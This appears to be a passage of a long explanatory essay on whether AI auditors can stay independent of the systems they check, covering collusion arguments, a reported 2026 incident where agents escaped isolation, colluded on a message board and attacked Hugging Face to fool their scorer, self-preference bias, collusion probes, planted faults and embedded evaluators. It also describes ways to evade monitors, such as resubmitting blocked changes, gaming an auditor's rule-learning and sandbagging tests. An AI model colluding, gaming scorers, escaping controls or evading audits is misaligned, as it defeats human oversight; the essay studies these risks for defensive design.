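Drexler's conditions mostly work by lowering *p*. If *r* is 1, *L* is 10 and *G* is 100, silence is the better choice only when *p* is above 10%, and a good design might keep it below that. But if *G* is a million, that threshold falls to about one in 91,000.

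Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once people have an aligned superintelligence, misaligned AIs will never get another chance at the universe's resources. They therefore expect AIs doing safety research to search hardest for ways to collude just as the work nears completion. They also note that current models can send each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately.

Their argument requires the auditor to have a goal that only a successful scheme can achieve. Capping the auditor's possible reward would weaken this incentive to collude, just as it weakens promises of distant rewards. Drexler's argument assumes less about the auditor's goals, but it requires designers to keep *p* low when the systems may be much better than they are at finding ways to cooperate.

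Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, objects that realistic checks mostly don't need to rely on what AI systems have an incentive to do. Developers can instead keep training and searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. He points out that arguing that AI systems will cooperate doesn't establish that nothing developers can select for in training will work as a check, and the pessimistic case needs both claims.

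The software company could do this kind of selection by planting faults, since training would change any auditor that let them through. That should remove an auditor that always colludes, but not one that can tell planted faults from real ones, which could report every planted fault and still let the real ones through. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest when the auditor can't tell whether it is being tested, which is more likely if the auditor is narrow.

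### Whether a narrow auditor can make a deal

To take part in a deal, an auditor has to notice the offer, want what is offered, expect to receive it, and change its verdict as a result. A large general model could plausibly do all of this. A hand-written rule can't notice an offer, and a small classifier trained on code changes probably can't either.

A small language model is harder to classify. If it passed a change because a code comment read "pass this and we both benefit", but it neither wanted anything nor expected a reward, that would be manipulation rather than a deal. It would also be manipulation if the large system exploited a flaw in the auditor that it had found by trial and error. In both cases the two systems might seem to be cooperating, but only the large one would be pursuing a goal.

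Both sides of the dispute have more capable auditors in mind than these simple ones. Drexler wants to use superintelligent critics, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about monitors clever enough to follow another AI's tricks. The dispute doesn't apply to a very narrow auditor, which can't make a bargain. But if that auditor misses too many faults and the company adds a more capable one to help, collusion becomes possible again.

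### The message board of July 2026

The agents that hacked Hugging Face were general models, and they started cooperating within hours. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 got onto an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. According to Wijk and colleagues, many set out to fool their scorer because their tasks were impossible. They attacked Hugging Face largely to try to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

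Several conditions that Drexler expects to help collusion were present. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They could all read the same board, and many ran for days, long enough to see what the others were doing and respond.

Two conditions that should disrupt collusion were also present. There were many agents, and a single report to a human might have ended the project. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none would report it was about six in a million. None did, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered it. The most likely reason is that copies of one model don't make independent decisions. The incident fits Drexler's view of similarity and open communication, but it is a reason not to rely on having many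 agents. Because all the conditions occurred together, the incident can't show which mattered most.

The agents were also less selfish than the actors in Drexler's argument. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they didn't seem to leave the work to others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, to gather information for the rest. They often gave up little by doing this, because they expected to fail their own tasks anyway. Even so, a design that gives agents no incentive to collude may not stop an agent that helps its peers out of habit. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain the habit, but the investigators didn't look into it. A company would be wise to avoid training its auditor this way.

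Christiano predicted that early AI systems wouldn't cooperate by reading each other's code, because the code would be too messy, and would have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do. The agents on the board judged each other in roughly this way. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Apparently the agents could cooperate on a large scale without much proof that their partners were reliable.

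None of the 1,200 agents was an auditor, which limits what the incident shows about auditing. Among the few that considered alerting someone, the reasons for not doing so included that it wasn't their task and that they saw no easy way to reach a human. Some raised concerns on the message board instead. A purpose-built auditor has both the task of reporting and a channel for it.

Objections sometimes changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third vetoed it as social engineering. The incident strongly suggests that a company shouldn't count on working agents to report each other, though it provides little evidence about whether a dedicated auditor would stay silent. It also suggests keeping auditing separate from the work being audited. METR's investigators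 couldn't do this when GPT-5.6 Sol analysed an attack that its own copies had joined.

### Leniency without an agreement

An auditor can favour the audited system without any deal if it prefers work like its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three language models to compare summaries of news articles, and the models tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could also tell its summaries from those of humans and two other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion. On one of the two sets of articles, when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary now labelled as their own.

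Some self-preference may be justified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always writes better than a weak rival would be right to prefer its own work every time, yet early measurements could count this as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that many earlier studies had each model judge a different set of competitors, which made it hard to tell why models preferred their own work.

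*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models rate the same action presented in two ways, either in a new conversation as something a user had sent, or as something the model had just done itself. The ten models tested were generally more lenient when the action was presented as their own, though not every model was on every task. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

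The bias also made models worse at telling good work from bad. When models rated their own code in a new conversation, they rated a working change above a broken one about 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when they gave the rating in the same reply as the code. Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor letting it reason more made much difference.

Khullar and colleagues note that the result resembles collusion between scheming AIs, although these models were probably not scheming. Ordinary tests can miss the problem because they usually use ready-made examples, and the bias is strongest for work the model has just produced. The software company can avoid most of this bias by having its auditor judge each change in a new conversation. A narrow auditor that never writes code has no work of its own to favour. But it might learn the large system's preferences if the company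 trained it to imitate that system's judgements.

### A checker outside the committee

Adding advisers can make a decision worse if they all recommend the same wrong answer. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) simulated an AI doctor that took advice from four AI assistants while answering 50 questions about common medicines. The researchers instructed all four assistants to recommend the same wrong treatment and to cite vague "updated protocols". For high blood pressure, for example, the assistants insisted on hydroxyzine instead of lisinopril, the guideline drug.

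An AI doctor programmed to follow the consensus was wrong every time. Versions told to respect the majority or to reason independently were each wrong 98% of the time. The researchers then added a verifier that checked the doctor's prescription against written guidelines and could overrule it. With the verifier, all 50 prescriptions were correct.

The experiment's design contributed a lot to the perfect score. The correct answers came from clinical guidelines, and the verifier also consulted guidelines, so it had something close to an answer key. The independent doctor's failures included cases of the right drug at the wrong dose, which the assistants may not have caused. Because the assistants were following instructions, the experiment can't show whether AI systems would collude without being told to.

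In smaller trials, doctors that followed the consensus resisted two colluding assistants but gave in to four or six, while the verifier blocked the wrong drug in every case. The verifier didn't count votes, so a larger majority had no more influence on it. It met Drexler's condition that one defector should be enough to stop a scheme, and it needed only a rule book and the final say to do so. At the software company, a fixed rule with the power to block changes could do the same for the harms it covers.

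### Signs of collusion inside the models

If an auditor and a large system agreed on a secret signal, people reading their messages might not notice. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked instead at *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula that scores how closely an agent's activations resemble those of a colluding agent. The training examples came from simulated four-member committees in which some members secretly steered the vote.

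The researchers then combined the agents' scores in several ways. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.5, which suggests that two agents are working together, while four similar scores give a result near zero.

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* used a game of blackjack as its hardest test. One agent counted cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code they had invented beforehand and hidden in ordinary table talk. On each of four models, the best method ranked a colluding game above an honest one at least 99% of the time, although the probe had been trained only on committees. Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for suspicious behaviour in the same table talk, flagged every game, including the honest ones.

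These results don't yet make the probe a dependable alarm. No single method was best on every task, so a company wouldn't know in advance which to use. The blackjack test also had only 20 honest games, too few to establish the false-positive rate near 0.1% that the software company needs. A detector that wrongly flagged 14% of honest games would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

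The agents in these tests had also been told to collude. Rose and colleagues' probes worked only partly on agents that started colluding without being told to. Reading the transcripts would have helped little there, since in one of those settings the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases. Rose and colleagues also cite a later study of agents that knew about the monitoring, in which the probes still ranked colluding groups above honest ones fairly well, but the share of colluding groups they caught at a fixed cut-off could fall sharply.

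Collusion, as defined in this work, requires the agents to communicate, at least indirectly. If two similar models each approved a harmful change without communicating, because each expected the other to approve it, that wouldn't count as collusion, and the tests don't show whether a probe would detect it.

A probe is a very narrow auditor. It multiplies and adds numbers, has no aims, and can't take part in a deal. But it needs access to the inside of every model it checks. Developers have that access to their own models, and anyone can get it for models whose weights are public. A regulator that wanted to probe the software company's large system would have to get access from the company.

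## Independence: how it could be secured

An auditor can depend on the audited side for more than access. The audited side may also supply the auditor's underlying model, produce the records it reads, choose it, pay for it, or have the power to overrule it. Removing one of these ties usually leaves the others in place. For example, an auditor that a regulator chose and paid for might still be a copy of the system it audits.

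### An auditor from another developer

The software company could get its auditor from another developer that has a different family of models. This addresses collusion between copies and the leniency that models show towards their own work. It should also help a company that runs two auditors, because models with different origins are less likely to miss the same faults.

How much a second auditor adds depends on the correlation between the two auditors' misses, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same changes. If each misses a share *m* of harmful changes, the share that both miss is

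m² + ρm(1 − m)

With *m* at 5% and ten harmful changes a day, the results are:

| Correlation | Share that both miss | Harmful changes that get past both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | One every 40 days |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | One every 14 days |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | One every 4 days |
| 1 | 5% | One every 2 days |

If two auditors each miss 5% of harmful changes and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second auditor misses more than half of what the first one misses. Adding more auditors of the same kind barely helps. In a simple model where all the auditors share one verdict on half the cases and judge the other half independently, a hundred of them would still miss 2.5% of harmful changes.

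The 0.5 is only an illustration, and using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee a low figure. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of other developers' models. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which using a wider variety of models reduced collusion among language-model agents. But models that collude less may still make the same mistakes.

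The main drawback of using an outside model as the auditor is the loss of confidentiality, since the company may have to send every change to a competitor's model. A small auditor would help because the company could run it on its own machines. The outside model may also be worse at auditing than the company's own.

### Records out of the large system's reach

To guard against selected tests and altered logs, the company can run the tests on a separate machine and send its logs straight to storage that the large system can't write to.

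*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this principle to everything an AI agent writes. The agent's comments, change descriptions and tests don't count as evidence until something independent confirms them. A checking tool that the agent helped build isn't independent, because it may share the agent's blind spots or contain gaps the agent left deliberately.

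This is expensive for a company whose large system is also its fastest programmer, because people or another AI have to write the tests and tools instead. Protecting the records doesn't stop the agent from influencing how people read them. Barrett and colleagues note that the description of a change can steer a reviewer's attention even if the reviewer doesn't see the agent's full explanation.

### A safety case that assumes the agent is the better programmer

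A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Barrett and colleagues wrote one for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write its robots' software. They began with a real safety case from Google DeepMind, which relied on the assumption that the oversight a company applies to its staff would work about as well on an AI. They dropped this assumption because it included no measurable quantity, so no result could count against it.

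Their replacement starts by describing the opponent, an agent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. It has read all the existing code and knows exactly how the review process works. It can spread an attack over any number of changes within three months. But it can't write to the systems that check its work, or to the record that links each change to an approved request.

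Reviewers can't count on outsmarting such an agent, so the argument relies on three other properties:

- Every change goes through the checks, with no sampling.
- The checks run where the agent can't reach them, on tools that miss different things.
- Some checks examine the agent's changes together, as a history, to find attacks that no single change reveals.

Two people also review each safety-relevant change, at first without the agent's explanation. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws everything the agent has written since the last verified version. A new version of the agent may propose changes but can't add them to the product until it has passed the tests again. In case these measures fail, the robots have physical limits that no software can override.

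For one part of the case, the target is to keep the chance that scheming leads to serious harm through the robots' code below 1 in 40,000 over three months. Suppose the agent makes one attempt in that time, and the physical limits prevent harm from 99 in 100 of the faults that get past the checks. The checks can then miss at most 1 attempt in 400, or 0.25%. Two auditors that each miss 5% would just meet this limit if they were independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of harm would be about 1 in 3,800, more than ten times the target.

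RobotCorp's case is still a plan, since none of the evidence for its oversight controls exists yet. Barrett and colleagues offer it as grounds for funding more work, not for deploying the agent. They list as a serious open objection the requirement that the controls not share a way of failing. The agent can also split an attack over any number of changes, but the planned test of the history check uses attacks split over two to five.

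Even so, the approach suits narrow auditors well. A program can check that every change matches an approved request without understanding the change, and the agent's skill as a programmer doesn't make that check harder.

### Planted cases

Planting faults with known answers lets a company measure its auditor's errors without needing a better auditor. It can also deter the auditor from favouring the large system, since any change it lets through might be a test. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes how the group does this at scale. The group collects records of real coding agents and inserts failures from a library of more than 40 types, some based on actual incidents and some on theoretical worries such as scheming.

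The number of planted faults a company needs depends on what it wants to show. To be 95% confident that an auditor misses fewer than 5% of faults like the planted ones, it needs 59 planted faults with no misses. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.25% get past both auditors in a pair, it needs about 1,200 with no joint misses. It can detect a strong correlation between the auditors' misses with far fewer. If each auditor has a 5% miss rate, the average number of faults that both miss out of 200 would be about 0.5 if their misses were independent and about five if the correlation were 0.5.

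Two auditors could still look independent when tested on planted faults but share a blind spot for an unfamiliar kind of fault. Barrett and colleagues propose a harder test, in which a team of attackers learns which of its attempts the checks rejected and tries again. This is closer to what the large system could do, but it takes skilled people a lot of time.

An auditor might also recognise the tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an August 2026 finding by the nonprofit lab Transluce that leading models adapt to whoever they believe they are talking to, and tended to answer staff of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. A narrow auditor that sees only code has fewer clues that it is being tested, provided that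 the planted faults look like real ones.

### Choosing, paying and rotating auditors

Auditors are often captured because the party being audited chooses and pays them, and the Gujarat experiment supports having a third party do both. For an AI auditor, that third party would also have to control the training data and the threshold for blocking a change. A company can do part of this internally at little cost. For example, Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team training agents to perform well not set the thresholds for detecting misconduct.

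An outside body will know less about the company's software, so it may choose an auditor that raises more false alarms. It also needs funding. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator with outside funding doesn't depend on a company's fees, but it may still worry that criticising the company will reduce its access next time.

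Rotating auditors also helps, because keeping the same auditor gives the large system time to learn that auditor's flaws. Suppose the company has five auditors, and the large system has found a trick that fools just one of them. The trick always works if that auditor checks every change, but if the company picks an auditor at random each time, it works on average once in five tries and sets off an alarm the other four times.

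Those alarms need to have consequences, because if the large system can resubmit a blocked change, it has an 89% chance of getting the trick past the auditors within ten tries. Having all five auditors check every change would stop the trick completely, but it would take five times as much computation and produce more false alarms.

### Rewarding the first to report

Competition authorities break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. They suggest a similar rule for AI agents, under which the first agent to report a deal and hand over its logs escapes any penalty. Dedicated "whistleblower" agents could also earn rewards for finding collusion among other agents.

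This would raise an auditor's reward for an honest report, but somebody would have to verify the reports. Agents might accuse each other falsely, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. The rewards also wouldn't draw a confession from an agent that learned to collude without representing it as collusion.

Leniency also depends on each member expecting that another might confess first. Copies of one model may have little reason to expect this if they predict that they will all reason alike. It should therefore work better between an auditor and an audited system from different developers.

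### An auditor that can only refuse

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the damage that a corrupted auditor can do. In its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a rule engine checks any action with legal consequences against machine-readable contracts and laws before an AI agent can take it. The engine can allow the action, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or pass it to another control system. An auditor working alongside the engine learns from that person's past decisions. It can deny an action, narrow it or require further approval, but it can never turn a denial into permission.

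An action goes ahead only if the rules allow it and the auditor doesn't object, so adding the auditor can't let through anything the rules would have stopped. If the large system manipulates the auditor or makes a deal with it, the most it can achieve is to stop the auditor from objecting, which leaves the company no worse off than without an auditor.

That is a strong guarantee where the rules are strict, but most of the software company's changes break no explicit rule. If the rules allow these changes by default, any change that the auditor doesn't flag is approved. The company could instead require a person to approve every change, but nobody can read 10,000 a day, so people would probably have to review only the changes that the auditor flagged. At a false-positive rate of 1% and ten minutes a case, reviewing the false positives would take about 17 hours of work a day, and harmful changes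 that the auditor missed would still go through.

Blycha and colleagues point out that a wrongful refusal can also do harm, since it might put a company in breach of contract, so their contracts limit how far the auditor may narrow an agent's powers. They also worry that too many referrals would tire the responsible person into approving by reflex. Their design caps the rate of referrals and, when too many arrive, narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver.

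The large system could also exploit the auditor's learning process, though this weakness is less obvious. If a person keeps approving one kind of action, the auditor can propose a rule that allows it automatically, and the person has to agree only once. The large system could submit harmless actions of that kind until the company adopted the rule, then submit a harmful one. The auditor would not have approved any of these actions itself, but its proposal would have expanded what the large system could do. A company could prevent this by not letting the auditor propose rules, but the auditor would then have to refer more actions to a person.

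Blycha and colleagues haven't yet tested the design, but they cite two studies of simpler rule layers around models that give government advice. In one, a model with 8 billion parameters inside such a layer was better at refusing the right requests than any of the leading models tested without one. This result is encouraging for small models, but language models wrote and checked the test questions, and neither study involved agents taking actions.

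### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Someone also has to check that a company uses the auditor it describes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same kind of access as the companies' own risk teams have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

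In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's alignment tests.

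Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but welcomed the credible partners and valuable investigations that OpenAI had accepted voluntarily.

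Earlier arrangements gave companies more control over what the public learned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and gave its opinion of Anthropic's redactions.

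| Arrangement | What the company can do to the findings |
| --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | Withhold approval for any non-public information |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | Redact its own report, with METR commenting on the redactions |

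Whoever can redact an audit report can hide a failure without changing the verdict. Amodei said that Anthropic couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR's review of Opus 4.6 suggests that an evaluator that has seen the full text can partly remedy this by telling the public whether the reasons for the cuts are sound. Apollo Research's agreement serves a similar purpose by letting it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Delaying a report does the most harm when the company launches a product in the meantime.

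Working inside a company can also make auditors lenient. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends. But he also thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. An AI auditor avoids the friendships but can't easily find out from an engineer which logs are missing.

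The two kinds of auditor can do different jobs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which outside evaluators then try to verify or refute. The software company might claim that its auditor sees every change, that it misses fewer than 5% of planted leaks, and that the large system can't write to the logs. A few people could test all three claims in weeks, without reading 10,000 changes a day. Apollo Research warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

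### Who audits the auditors

If every auditor needs another to check it, the chain seems to have no end, but one reply is that each level has less to check. For example, a second auditor could recheck a random 100 of the 10,000 daily changes, and a person could recheck five of those. A third or fourth level would add almost no work.

Sampling is weak against rare harm, though. If the first auditor passed all ten harmful changes every day, the second would see about one every ten days. That would reveal a useless auditor within weeks, but about a hundred harmful changes would already have gone through.

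More importantly, the chain of auditors must end in a check that doesn't need a cleverer auditor, because nothing is cleverer than the most capable system. Some checks need no cleverness. Anyone can rerun a proof checker, and a clerk with a list of the planted faults could score the auditor. An outside engineer can inspect the company's computers to see whether the large system has permission to write to the logs.

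Auditors can also check one another without forming a chain. In Blycha and colleagues' design, when agents from two companies deal with each other, each company's rule engine judges the action separately, and the system records any disagreement. This works best when the companies have opposed interests, as a buyer and a seller do. It protects outsiders less if both companies would gain from ignoring a harm.

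A person eventually has to decide whether all this is good enough, and Barrett and colleagues suggest testing that person too. In one test, an expert plants an error in the safety case and sees whether the decision-maker finds it. In another, the expert changes an assumption, such as how well the oversight works, and the decision-maker has to predict which conclusions would fail. They haven't tried these tests on anyone.

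The chain of oversight can end in simple checks and a tested decision-maker, but someone still has to choose which faults to plant and which theorem to prove. Checking the auditor more thoroughly won't reveal a mistake in those choices.

### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost considers a superintelligence that people have given limited powers to govern, but the reasoning also applies to auditing. Today, several separate checks keep a powerful institution accountable, and weakness in one doesn't spread to the others. For instance, a central bank that explains its reasoning badly may still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders.

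Rost argues that these checks stay separate only because the overseers understand the institution well enough to judge it. If a system's abilities go far enough beyond theirs, they can't follow its explanations, evaluate its answers or tell when to penalise it, so all three checks weaken together. At the software company, ten different auditors might therefore offer little more protection than one if they all relied on understanding the large system's code.

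The correlation in the earlier arithmetic would then rise as the capability gap widened. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent at RobotCorp has found a kind of attack that no reviewer or tool can recognise, and that otherwise the checks miss 0.25%. The overall miss rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 1.25%

With the physical limits described earlier, the chance of harm is about 1 in 8,000, or five times the target. More checks of the same kind could never bring the miss rate below 1%.

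Part of Rost's argument is true by definition, because he calls a capability gap "radical" at the point where overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for such checks to work. The definition doesn't settle whether a particular system has reached that point on a particular task. Overseers might be unable to evaluate a system's redesign of the company's security but still able to check whether it followed a rule about where the password file may go. Rost also finds that some safeguards, including the ability to correct or shut down a system, fail for other reasons.

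Several of the measures for auditors don't require anyone to understand the large system. A robot's physical limits work the same way whether a fault is obvious or incomprehensible. A proof checker can verify a proof without following the idea behind it. Write protection, random assignment and suspension don't depend on reading code. A company worried about joint failure would benefit more from adding one of these measures than from adding another reviewer.

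But many of these measures depend on computer security. A large system that broke into the machines that run the company's checks could alter the logs, fake the test results, choose its own auditor and disable the command that suspends it. The Hugging Face agents got around the isolation OpenAI had intended for them, so a break-in isn't a remote possibility. Physical limits would survive one, but a software company can use few of them, apart from keeping some machines off the network.

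RobotCorp may be able to detect a growing capability gap before it becomes dangerous, because its rule that each new version of the agent must pass the tests again would give it a detection rate for each version. If each new version's planted attacks got past the checks more often than the last version's, the company could stop upgrading before the checks became useless. This would fail if the agent deliberately planted weak attacks during the tests, or if a single upgrade took the checks from effective to useless.
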